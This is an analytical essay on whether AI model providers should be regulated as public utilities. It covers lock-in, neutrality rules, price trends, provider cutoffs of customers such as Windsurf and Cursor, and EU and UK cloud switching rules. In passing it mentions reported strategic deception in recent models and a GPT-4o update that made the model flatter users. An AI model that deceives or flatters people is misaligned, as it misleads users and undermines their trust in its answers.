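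Under an equal-treatment rule, a provider could keep its applications but would have to offer outside developers the same prices, speeds and model versions as its own teams. The rule is meant to prevent favouritism, which can be blatant or very slight. In 2023 Microsoft reportedly threatened to cut off search engines that used its search data to train their own AI models. In a subtler case, Narechania and Sitaraman imagine someone asking Bing, Microsoft's search engine, what to do at the weekend and getting a suggestion to play *Call of Duty*, which Microsoft owns.

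Equal treatment may not prevent a price squeeze, in which a supplier charges its competitors so much that they cannot match its own retail price. Suppose a provider sells a coding assistant for $20 a month and charges a rival $25 for the model access needed to serve one user. The provider can charge its own coding division the same $25, because that money never leaves the company. To protect the rival, a regulator would have to cap the access price or require a workable margin between the two prices.

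Price control also deals with the simpler problem of overcharging customers who cannot leave. A regulator might cap the price per token or limit increases at renewal. A sensible cap would be hard to set while list prices are falling quickly, because it might be well above what anyone was charging by the time it took effect.

Interoperability rules address lock-in more directly. They might require a model provider to accept requests in a common format, connect to agent tools through a shared standard, and give departing customers a usable copy of their stored data. Such rules would also help in emergencies. Narechania and Sitaraman note that when a cloud company fails, its customers cannot easily restart their systems on another company's service.

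A duty to serve would prevent a provider from turning away customers because they were small, unprofitable or competitors. During a shortage of computing power, the provider could not simply put its preferred customers first. Its published terms could still exclude people who want help building weapons, but someone would have to write and enforce that exclusion.

Reliability duties would cover the quality and continuity of the service. For a model provider, they might include backup capacity, prompt reports of failures, and minimum notice before retiring a model. Narechania and Sitaraman worry about flaws as much as outages. If hospitals everywhere relied on one model for a diagnosis and that model's training data were faulty, they would all make the same mistake.

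Most of these tools reduce dependence on one provider rather than on AI itself. Reliability duties are a partial exception because they make a general failure less likely.

The tools also don't directly change what goes into a model. Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, argues that governing AI requires governing data, because developers train models on online content shaped by systems built to extract information from people and influence their behaviour. Narechania and Sitaraman think market structure matters here too, because a company with no competitors in cancer-diagnosis software has little reason to make it more accurate, and a competitor might win customers with a less biased product. They don't claim that competition would be enough.

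#### A public option

Public provision asks nothing of private companies. The government would build computing facilities or models of its own and open them to users alongside the private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman call this a public option and expect it to increase competition and guarantee a basic level of open access. A start-up that lost its private provider would have somewhere to go, as would a government agency that did not want to rely on contractors. Public Knowledge (2024) sets out a similar plan, in which access is affordable to everybody, the public has ultimate control over development, and funding is permanent. (Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest cooperatives, in which users own the company.)

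A public laboratory would have to spend billions of dollars every few months developing models, as Anthropic does, or accept a weaker model. A weaker model might still be good enough for many public services, and it would limit what private providers could charge for the same work. But it would not protect customers who need the best model available.

Some also doubt that governments know enough to do this well. *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024) responds to a Vanderbilt report that argues for public AI on national security grounds. Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, complains that papers on the government's role often rest on ideas six months out of date, a very long time in this industry. Supporters of public AI also worry about how governments spend the money. Vanderbilt Law School, in *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*,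 cautions that some public programmes are more likely than others to entrench monopolies. A programme that simply bought more capacity from the largest cloud companies could easily do that.

### Why write the rules in advance?

Antitrust law already covers some of the conduct that worries Narechania and Sitaraman, but they doubt that it would stop AI companies in time. The US Supreme Court has made several kinds of antitrust case hard to win. For example, a plaintiff who alleges predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to drive out competitors, must show that the company could probably recover its losses later. Anyone who challenged the one-dollar offers to federal agencies as predatory pricing would have to show this.

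Price squeezes are no easier to challenge. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices for the lines they needed while selling its own service cheaply to the public. The Court decided that because AT&T had no duty to deal with them in the wholesale market, it did not have to treat them the same as its own business. A start-up in the coding example above would have much the same complaint, and could expect a court to reject it.

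Even a successful lawsuit can take years, and it settles only one dispute. Many victims will not want to sue, because a start-up that sues its model provider still depends on that provider's model. A rule written in advance applies to every provider. Narechania and Sitaraman add that agencies can hire technical experts and revise their rules as circumstances change, whereas judges have to work from precedent.

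In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) reach a similar conclusion from existing law. They argue that the federal government has too often applied laws written for other industries to technology companies, and they compare it to programmers who keep patching old code until every new feature becomes harder to add. They want Congress to set up a new expert agency.

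Critics often object that AI changes too quickly for anyone to write sensible rules in advance. Narechania and Sitaraman reply with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early on, governments know too little about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, the industry is strong enough to resist. They argue that governments can avoid this dilemma with AI because the industry's structure is stable even though its products are not. This is convincing for cloud computing, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google still dominate, but less so for models, where both the leading company and the price of a given model can change within months.

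Narechania and Sitaraman count it as an advantage that agencies respond to elections and public opinion more than courts do. But if one agency controlled a provider's prices and choice of customers, an administration that wanted a favour from that provider would have considerable leverage over it.

### Other reasons for calling AI a utility

*Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, published in July 2025 by the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, starts from the dangers of AI rather than market power. It cites OpenAI's report that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological weapons, and evidence that Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus could help users obtain nuclear-grade uranium. It also cites a report for the state of California on signs of strategic deception in recent models. The article argues that AI models are similar enough to electricity infrastructure to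 justify regulating both as utilities, and it proposes a public jobs programme for workers displaced by AI.

These are good reasons for outside inspection, but they would apply just as well in a market with fifty providers and no switching costs. Licensing or compulsory testing could address these concerns without price control or a duty to serve. Utility regulation might add a way to pay for safety. An electricity company can recover its prudent costs through customers' bills, and a regulator could count safety testing among those costs. The rules would have to cover every provider, or customers might leave for a cheaper one that tested less.

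Others use the word "utility" to mean public ownership. In The Sun Daily's *Will AI become a public utility?* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters column from June, Mike Dolan discusses Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to take 50% stakes in the big AI companies. A sovereign wealth fund would hold the shares, distribute some of the profits and give the public a role in decisions about the technology. President Trump had shown interest in a plan for companies to hand over shares voluntarily. Dolan asks whether AI companies might eventually become "state-run utilities".

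Owning a company can conflict with regulating it. Dolan notes that the government's 10% stake in Intel, the chipmaker, rose in value from $10 billion to $50 billion in less than a year. A government that owned half of OpenAI would have a similar interest in its success, and would profit from the price increases for locked-in customers that a regulator is supposed to prevent. The Sanders plan might still spread the gains from AI more widely, but a separate body would have to protect customers.

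Sam Altman uses "utility" in yet another sense. At a BlackRock infrastructure summit in Washington in March 2026, he predicted that AI companies would sell intelligence much as other suppliers sell water or power, with customers paying "on a meter", according to IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell*. Fortune (2026) quotes him as wanting AI to be "too cheap to meter". The two remarks are hard to reconcile if taken literally, but both describe a cheap service that people use for everything.

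Charging by the meter does not make a company a utility in law. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* describes the legal arrangement for American electricity companies, in which a state grants a company a monopoly over a territory and in return imposes a duty to serve and controls its prices and investment. OpenAI has no such territory or duty. Sitaraman's broader test does not require a territory, but Altman's remark addresses only part of it. If the prediction comes true, AI will be a service and an input to a great many activities, but the test also depends on whether customers will be able to buy it from someone else.

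### Would regulation protect incumbents?

The electricity bargain also explains why critics suspect that utility regulation serves the companies it regulates. A firm may gladly accept the rules in exchange for a guaranteed market. Large companies can also afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than start-ups.

Sitaraman replies that this charge mistakes one effect of utility law for its purpose. Utility law has many aims, including building infrastructure and preventing suppliers from abusing their customers. Many of those customers are businesses. A factory that gets reliable electricity at a fair price benefits from regulation without capturing the regulator. Observers can therefore disagree about whether the same body of law restrains monopoly or favors business.

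Narechania and Sitaraman go further and argue that the right rules help newcomers. Their main example is the internet, where American regulators separated carrying traffic from building applications and required carriers to treat applications equally. Applications then grew exceptionally fast. The comparison works well for separation and neutrality rules because a start-up today needs fair access to a model, much as an early internet company needed fair access to the network.

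Sitaraman lists preventing "destructive competition" among the historical aims of utility regulation, and a rule written for that purpose would protect existing suppliers by design. Narechania and Sitaraman do not include exclusive territories, the most direct form of such protection, among their tools for AI. They also acknowledge that some duties they suggest, such as making model providers screen their users, could raise barriers to entry. A legislature could reduce that problem by applying the duties only to companies above a certain size.

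Price control is the hardest of the tools to defend against the charge that regulation protects incumbents. A regulator that promises a company a return on its data centres has a reason to protect the revenue that pays for them, even from a newcomer with a cheaper model.

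## The case for relying on competition

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a reply to Narechania and Sitaraman, makes the fullest argument for leaving AI to the market. Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, write only about general-purpose models and accept that the markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated.

Supporters of relying on competition begin with the current market, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have each had a plausible claim to the world's best model within the past few years. In 2017 Google looked like the obvious winner. Its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had far more money and computing power than any start-up. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. The leaders have also stayed close together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*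 records that in March 2026 Anthropic was 22 points ahead of OpenAI on a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers, with xAI and Google in between. On the leaderboard's chess-style scale, a 22-point lead means that voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time.

### Training costs and fast followers

Goldstein and Salib argue that training costs could turn a competitive market into a monopoly only if they were large compared with the market. GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million to train, and outside estimates for GPT-5 reached about $1 billion. Running ChatGPT for its users cost perhaps $5 billion, and forecasts put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. An upfront cost of $1 billion would not keep a well-funded rival out of a market that size.

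These figures still strictly fit the definition of a natural monopoly, because one firm would spend $6 billion to serve the market and two would spend $7 billion between them. But the second firm adds only 17% to the total, which seems a small price for having a competitor.

Rising costs have since weakened this step of the argument. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about four times as much on developing future models as on serving customers. If one firm with those costs served a whole market, a second would raise the total by 80%, because it would have to repeat the development spending. That spending covers research as well as training runs, but a company needs both to stay at the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's recent findings, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter,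 compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Revenue has grown too, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as earning at a rate of tens of billions of dollars a year by May. A newcomer can therefore hope to earn more than before, but it has to raise far more money first.

Much of the argument therefore rests on companies that follow the frontier without trying to match it. Goldstein and Salib give two reasons why following is cheap. One is that a model's capability rises with training compute according to a power law, so that each further improvement takes a multiplication of computing power. As an illustration, suppose performance P depends on compute C like this:

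P = k × C^0.1

Doubling performance would then take about 1,000 times as much compute. Because of the same diminishing returns, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach 79% of the leader's performance.

The other reason is that training methods keep improving. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months, so a model that cost $1 billion would cost $125 million two years later. Their main example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported in late 2024 that it had trained V3, a much better model than GPT-4, for just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure leaves out the research that made such a cheap model possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out similar costs, and that anyone can now repeat the work for about the same sum. They compare AI with an imaginary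 railway industry in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months, so that nobody would have worried for long about the first company's monopoly.

The weak point in the case for competition is that a slightly worse model may be worth much less. Suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task about 61% of the time, while one that is right 97% of the time will finish it only about 22% of the time. A model a few months behind the leader may therefore be a poor substitute for long agent tasks, though it is probably good enough for sorting emails.

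### Data and partnerships

Narechania and Sitaraman also expect a leading model to improve faster because it has more users to learn from. Goldstein and Salib think reinforcement learning has weakened this effect. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress depends much more on engineers who can build good problems and virtual environments to practise in than on records of what users typed. Too much training on users' approval can also make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o flatter people.

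Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that user data could become important again for jobs that a model cannot practise in a virtual environment. Their example is a model learning an electrician's work by watching video and directing a person's hands. A provider with a popular coding tool may already have similar data, since it can see which of the model's changes programmers keep.

In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, written for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, Abbott and Marar argue that developers can scrape public data, license private data or generate their own. They also argue that having suitable data matters more than having a lot of it. A facial recognition system for a large American city would learn more from 100,000 varied faces than from a million faces of one sex or race. By November 2024, seventeen laboratories had models that surpassed the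 original GPT-4.

That is good evidence that companies can enter the market, but weaker evidence that they can take customers from the leader. By Abbott and Marar's own figures, chatbots built on OpenAI's models had 73.9% of the chatbot market in December 2025, down from 74.7% three months earlier. They also define a barrier to entry narrowly, counting a cost as a barrier only if it leaves consumers worse off than the policy meant to remove it would. A critic therefore has to show that regulation would leave consumers better off before calling any cost a barrier.

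Start-ups also need computing power, which they mostly get from large cloud companies that invest in them. Competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and Britain have investigated whether these deals let the cloud companies extend their power into AI. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that the partnerships are more likely to be an efficient division of labour, in which the cloud company supplies money and data centres and the developer supplies expertise. Most developers deal with several cloud companies, which makes it harder for any one of them to shut out rivals. Barnett compares early intervention to arresting people for crimes they have not yet committed, as police do in the film *Minority Report*.

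Anthropic, which has three cloud suppliers, fits this description. But it still depends on those three as a group, and Goldstein and Salib's argument does not extend to cloud suppliers.

Barnett adds that digital markets have a history of sudden upsets. Nokia and BlackBerry seemed unbeatable in mobile phones until the iPhone arrived in 2007. Barnett also cites Microsoft Office, which is probably a closer parallel for a business that has built its work around AI. Google's office software had almost caught up by 2022, with 46% of users to Microsoft's 48% in one survey, but that was about sixteen years after Google entered the market.

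Barnett does want the government to intervene in one way, by enforcing copyright more strictly against AI developers. That would make training data more expensive, which would weaken Abbott and Marar's claim that newcomers can get it easily.

### What falling prices show

Goldstein and Salib treat falling prices as direct evidence of competition. They report that OpenAI's o3 cost $10 per million input tokens in January 2025 and that the more capable GPT-5 cost $1.25 that August. Epoch AI dates o3's release to April 2025, so the eightfold drop took about four months rather than seven.

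The cost of AI has continued to fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. An OpenAI model released on 31 January 2025 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at a cost of about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

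The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. This is close to what we would expect from Goldstein and Salib's account.

Other measures show a slower fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index from 21,024 list prices, adjusted for each model's capability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used weekly sales on OpenRouter.

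| Measure | Source | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed test score | Roodman and Bye | down about 92% |
| Price of AI use, adjusted for quality | Zhang and colleagues | down about 70% |
| List price per token, adjusted for quality | Zhu | down about 40% |
| Average list price per token, unadjusted | Zhu | up about 7% |

Zhu's 40% estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 10% to 59%, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Most businesses care about the price of completing a whole task, and Zhu could not establish that this price fell.

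The gap between the rows comes largely from new models. Roodman and Bye follow whichever model is cheapest at the time, whereas Zhu includes the whole range on sale. Zhu finds that a model's own price barely changes after its release, as do Zhang and colleagues. A customer who keeps using the same version therefore misses almost all the saving.

Customers can sometimes get the saving without changing providers, since both models in Roodman and Bye's science example came from OpenAI. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) concludes that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because the leaders' own models keep getting cheaper at every level of ability. These falling prices help customers who want to stay, but they also make the leaders' position more secure than Goldstein and Salib suggest.

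Falling prices do not prove that a market is competitive. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out that competition can push a price down only as far as the competitive level, while technical progress can keep lowering the price. A monopolist whose costs fell thirteenfold would usually cut its price too. Electricity became much cheaper in the United States during decades when regulated monopolies sold most of it.

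### Profit as a reward for innovation

Even if the leading companies make unusually high profits, Goldstein and Salib think this may be good. They draw on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for work on growth through "creative destruction", in which each innovation destroys the profits from the one before. Patents similarly give inventors a temporary monopoly to compensate them for the cost of inventing.

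A simplified version of Aghion and Howitt's model gives the value of taking the lead as

V = π / (r + λ)

where π is the yearly profit from being ahead, r is the interest rate, and λ is the rate at which rivals overtake the leader. Suppose a lead earns $4 billion a year and lasts six months on average, so that λ is 2, and interest is 10%. The lead is then worth about $1.9 billion, and no company would sensibly spend more than that to win it. A price cap that halved the yearly profit would also halve the most that a company would spend on a better model.

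By itself, this formula implies that less competition always produces more innovation. Later models by Aghion and others add companies that innovate to escape close rivals. Together, the two effects produce the "sweet spot" that Goldstein and Salib describe, where a company faces enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from its improvements. They think the AI market may already be near this point. About four companies compete at the frontier and can charge more for their newest models until cheaper followers catch up.

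Leads appear to be short in the OpenRouter data. Zhang and colleagues find that a frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, and that newer models from rival companies take about four-fifths of what it loses. But the marketplace was growing so quickly that the typical frontier model still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than before, so the profits from a lead may last much longer than the lead. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the race produces too little investment rather than too much, although this depends on a simplified model of how customers choose and companies set prices.

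### Why they advise doing nothing for now

Goldstein and Salib object to utility regulation mainly because it would require a government to decide what a good AI model is. A regulator would have to set quality standards itself or choose among companies that promised to meet its specifications. They doubt that officials would be good at this and, more importantly, they think nobody is. Leading researchers disagree about which methods will work, and the only way to find out is for many companies to make expensive bets, most of which will fail. A regulator that fixed its standards in the summer of 2024 would have done so just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September.

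Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, they would therefore do "nothing, at least for now". They expect the gains from innovation to outweigh the waste of several companies training similar models. They also doubt that a public laboratory could compete for scarce chips and engineers when Meta has reportedly offered pay packages of $100 million, but they would support one that pursued a goal private companies were likely to neglect. They favour regulating AI's dangers, including its use in biological weapons and cyberattacks, separately from market power.

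Goldstein and Salib's advice to wait depends on being able to regulate later. Narechania and Sitaraman worry that by then the industry will be strong enough to resist. Goldstein and Salib answer, in effect, that waiting does little harm while trailing companies keep catching up with the leaders, so a sustained slowdown in their progress toward the leaders would be a good reason to reconsider.

They also sketch a possible future in which competition has worked. By 2045, four AI companies do about 6% of the world's economic activity and take in $10 trillion each, but rivals have driven their profit margins down to around 1%, and most of the gains go to everyone else. Nobody would need to depend on a single provider, but the world would depend very heavily on AI. Competition does not reduce that kind of dependence, and probably increases it by making AI cheaper.

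### Lock-in with many sellers

Goldstein and Salib make a strong case that AI models are not a natural monopoly, showing that followers can build good models cheaply. But they mention switching costs only in passing, and these can lock in a customer even when there are many sellers. In the two-year model of lock-in, the current supplier adds the customer's switching cost to its price whether it has one rival or twenty.

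*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a market in which deployers' experience with the incumbent's model doesn't carry over to a different family of models. The incumbent therefore keeps an advantage over a low-priced newcomer, regardless of which model is better.

Fast followers may give providers a reason to create lock-in. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* observes that a company cannot keep its market with a fixed level of capability when open models are so close behind. It has to build better models or offer better services, such as integrations with other software. Customers may want those integrations, but using them makes it harder to switch providers. Similarly, the differences in style and strengths that Goldstein and Salib describe leave room for several companies but make each company's model harder to replace.

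Lock-in also weakens the argument about innovation, because even the best level of competition encourages innovation only if customers leave when something better appears. If they can't leave, a company keeps earning from them after a rival builds a better model, and the rival earns less from building it. The extra profit from lock-in rewards companies for signing up customers early rather than for building a better model.

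Goldstein and Salib would probably reply that lock-in cannot last when products improve this quickly. A customer might put up with a lot of inconvenience to switch to a model that is far better or 90% cheaper. Customers may also have received an upfront discount in return for being locked in. Zhang and colleagues offer some support for this reply. They found that older models lost ground within individual applications, which means their developers were changing models.

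However, OpenRouter lets a buyer switch by changing one piece of text, and it attracts buyers who want that freedom. Even there, the rate of switching varied by task. A frontier model's share halved in about nine weeks for programming and seven months for role-play, and did not decline for translation. Zhang and colleagues expect businesses that have tested a model and built it into their systems to move more slowly. The reply is convincing for a start-up that already sends its requests through a marketplace, but much less so for a hospital that needs four months to approve a new model.

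### Does utility regulation require a monopoly?

Goldstein and Salib describe utility regulation as an arrangement in which the government lets one firm dominate a market and then controls its price and quality. This is roughly how many American states treat electricity, but Sitaraman's criteria also cover markets with a few large firms and firms whose customers cannot easily leave. Several utility rules don't require a monopoly. Five competing providers could all have a duty to serve or to treat customers equally, and an interoperability rule only makes sense if there is more than one system to connect.

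They would likely reply that even these duties would require officials to define a product that keeps changing. To enforce equal treatment, a regulator would have to decide whether outside developers were getting the same model as the provider's own coding team, which is hard if the provider trains the model and the coding tool together. The duty could also discourage investment if part of the reward for building a better model is using it first in the provider's own products.

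But Goldstein and Salib have less reason to oppose rules that make switching easier. They write that proposals designed to increase competition fit their analysis, and a rule that let customers take their data to a rival would increase competition. Their objection to price control would still apply, because a price cap reduces the reward for building a better model even when several companies are trying to build one.

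## The case for narrower rules on switching and neutrality

Supporters of narrower rules would let model providers set their own prices and let anyone enter the market. They would only forbid providers from trapping customers who want to leave and from favouring their own products over those of customers who rely on their models. Goldstein and Salib's main objection to utility regulation is that officials would have to judge models. That objection doesn't apply to a ban on exit fees, and it applies less to a neutrality rule than to a price cap. Someone who rejects utility regulation could therefore still accept these narrower rules.

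### The AI neutrality bill

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) sets out the neutrality rule in detail and includes a sample bill for Congress. The idea comes from net neutrality, Tim Wu's 2003 proposal that broadband companies treat internet traffic equally. English courts applied a similar duty to inns from at least the fourteenth century.

The bill's general rule would forbid a model provider to discriminate unreasonably among "similarly situated" customers. This covers prices and discounts, as well as less visible differences in service, such as slower responses, lower request limits, or later access to the newest version. The provider's own applications and the companies it has invested in count as customers, so Anthropic would have to treat Claude Code like any other coding tool. A provider could still charge more for faster service if it offered the same deal to everyone in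 a similar position.

Some practices would be illegal in themselves. A provider could not charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once. It could not bundle its model with a product the model doesn't need, give its affiliates priority access to scarce computing power, or use confidential information from a customer's app to compete with that app. It would also have to publish its prices and its policies on service quality and refusals. The exceptions cover foreign adversaries, sanctions, legal orders, fraud and security incidents.

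The draft is stronger on neutrality than on switching. It bans fees for leaving, but it doesn't require a provider to hand over a customer's data or to accept requests in a common format. It also doesn't mention minimum-spend contracts, which make leaving harder than most fees do. Its neutrality rule, like any equal-treatment rule, wouldn't prevent a price squeeze.

Its definitions are also very broad. They cover anyone who offers a system that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to turn inputs into outputs. They set no minimum size, so a two-person company selling a translation model would have the same duties as OpenAI. Congress could fix this with a size threshold. Detecting a provider that slowed a rival's requests by a fraction of a second would be harder, which is one reason a regulator would need audit rights, the legal power to examine a system without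 relying on the provider's goodwill.

Ramzanali and Rajan consider other ways to achieve neutrality. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, could write a rule under its existing powers. They expect that to end in litigation. Courts could impose neutrality as a remedy in antitrust cases, one company at a time. Providers could also adopt it voluntarily, though they have little reason to.

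They also answer Goldstein and Salib's argument that frequent changes of leader discourage providers from abusing their power. A market may become a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power for the few months after a major release. A start-up that loses access to the leading model during those months may not survive until another provider takes the lead. This reply is fair if the leading model is far ahead of the next one, but a lead of a few points on a leaderboard would give a provider much less power.

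### When a customer is also a rival

Model providers have a growing reason to compete with their customers. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) argues that rival models are becoming so alike that nobody will earn much from selling access to them. Providers therefore look to applications to pay for their data centres. J.P. Morgan estimated that AI products would have to bring in $650 billion a year for investors to earn a 10% return.

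All three leading providers have terms that restrict competitors. OpenAI and Google forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models. Anthropic's terms go further and forbid using its services to build "a competing product or service". Since Anthropic now sells tools for programming, law and finance, that wording could apply to many of its customers.

In spring 2025 OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf, a coding tool with annual revenue of about $100 million, for $3 billion. Less than a month after the press reported a deal, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending Windsurf's access to Claude 3 Sonnet models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Anthropic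 also sold its own coding tool, Claude Code. Some of Windsurf's users left for competitors. OpenAI's purchase then fell through, and Cognition bought Windsurf. By late 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models and used one based on Claude by default.

Anthropic has also cut off other model developers. In August 2025 it ended OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had used the model to test GPT-5 before its launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude through the coding tool Cursor, an Anthropic customer.

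OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor itself after SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, bought the tool for $60 billion. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposes to end supply on 12 November 2026 and withholds its next model, Astra. The notice period of about two and a half months was the longest the contract allowed. OpenAI says it cannot trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, since Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated them.

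OpenAI's cutoff put Cursor in little danger. According to 鲍's *OpenAI断供Cursor引爆编程AI洗牌*, Cursor co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of its traffic at about 5%, and an Anthropic co-founder promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Anthropic, which was already doing business with SpaceX, was therefore willing to supply a tool owned by a rival developer, about fourteen months after Kaplan had called that odd. Commercial relationships seem to matter at least as much as any fixed principle about serving competitors.

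A neutrality rule might not settle these cases easily. Ramzanali and Rajan believe their bill would have protected Windsurf, but Anthropic could argue that a start-up about to be bought by OpenAI is not in the same position as an independent one. OpenAI's complaint about broken terms would be even harder to judge. A provider has a legitimate interest in stopping rivals from training models on its outputs, but the bill has no specific exception for this. A regulator would have to decide whether the refusal was reasonable and whether the provider treated other customers the same way when they broke those terms.

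Brookings doubts that cut-offs work very well at present, because a customer who loses one good model can usually switch to another, including cheap Chinese open-weight models. But if all the leading American providers enforced their terms against the same start-up, it would have far fewer choices. Brookings therefore supports a ban on unreasonable discrimination, but opposes banning providers from making applications, because their expertise is useful there.

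Providers may also discriminate more often by giving some customers worse service than by openly refusing them, and a customer who receives slower service may never know why. An FTC investigation found that a large cloud company had put the needs of its partner, a model developer, ahead of a start-up's access to leading chips.

Switching rules help customers who want to leave a provider, but not customers whose provider stops serving them. Constantin (2026) makes this point about the European Union's rules in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*. Neutrality rules address the second problem, so a legislature that wanted to solve both would need both kinds of rule.

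### Cloud computing as a trial

Europe is already trying switching rules in cloud computing, where customers face three main obstacles to leaving a provider. The first is exit fees for taking data out, usually charged by the gigabyte. At a hypothetical eight cents per gigabyte, a customer with 500 terabytes would pay $40,000. The second is proprietary services, such as a database that runs on only one company's cloud. Replacing them can cost much more than the exit fees because the customer has to rewrite its software. The third is licensing terms, since a cloud company that also sells other software can charge more for using that software on a rival's cloud.

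#### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, deals with the first obstacle directly and the second in part. Customers don't have to give more than two months' notice, and the provider normally has 30 days to complete the move. For basic computing and storage, the provider must help the customer reach a comparable service elsewhere. For more complex services, it only has to offer open interfaces and a usable export of the data.

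From 12 January 2027, providers cannot charge a customer for switching to a rival or to the customer's own computers, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *EU cloud switching fees end in January*. Until then, they may recover the cost of a switch. Providers can still charge for data that moves between two clouds a customer uses at the same time, and customers still bear their own migration costs. The ban therefore helps customers who leave outright more than those who want a second supplier as insurance.

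The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* adds voluntary standard clauses for cloud contracts. The Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025 to reduce compliance costs, would amend the Data Act along with privacy and AI laws, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). Member states agreed on their position on the data part of the package on 21 October 2026, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

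#### The EU's gatekeeper inquiries

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) places heavier duties on a few very large companies, which it calls gatekeepers. To qualify, a service normally needs at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, among other criteria. Cloud companies initially avoided designation because they sell mostly to enterprises, which makes individual users hard to count. In November 2025 the European Commission opened inquiries into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, using a power to designate companies that don't meet the user thresholds.

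The European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act on 8 December 2026 and gave the companies six months to comply. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites nearly two decades of market leadership and proprietary features that make switching difficult for businesses. It also finds that the companies' large investments in AI reinforce their position.

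Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, picks out two duties that fit cloud computing well. A gatekeeper must not restrict users from switching among the software services they reach through its platform, and it must let them move their data continuously and in real time. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. But legislators wrote few of the other duties with the cloud in mind, and a third inquiry is still examining whether the DMA suits the cloud. Google, which has about 14% of the world market, is not covered by the cloud designations.

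The DMA does not apply to AI models in the same way. Ramzanali and Wheeler note that its bans on self-preferencing and discriminatory access would suit the problems they describe, but that the Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services. The cloud designations might still help some AI customers indirectly. For instance, a bank that buys Claude through AWS might be able to use the rule on software services if Amazon made it hard to choose another model there.

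#### The British inquiry

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished its own cloud investigation in July 2025 and found that competition was not working well (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*). The next step was to consider whether AWS and Microsoft had "strategic market status", which would let the CMA write rules specific to each company.

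*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both companies had cut their switching fees by October 2026, but that the CMA still wanted them to do more. Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that barriers remained to switching clouds and to using several together.

The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would give Microsoft strategic market status in business software. The consultation has closed, and a decision is due in 2027. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) lists cloud licensing, interoperability and AI features among the possible subjects for further work. After designation, the CMA would still have to write a rule to change Microsoft's licensing terms.

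#### How much has switching increased?

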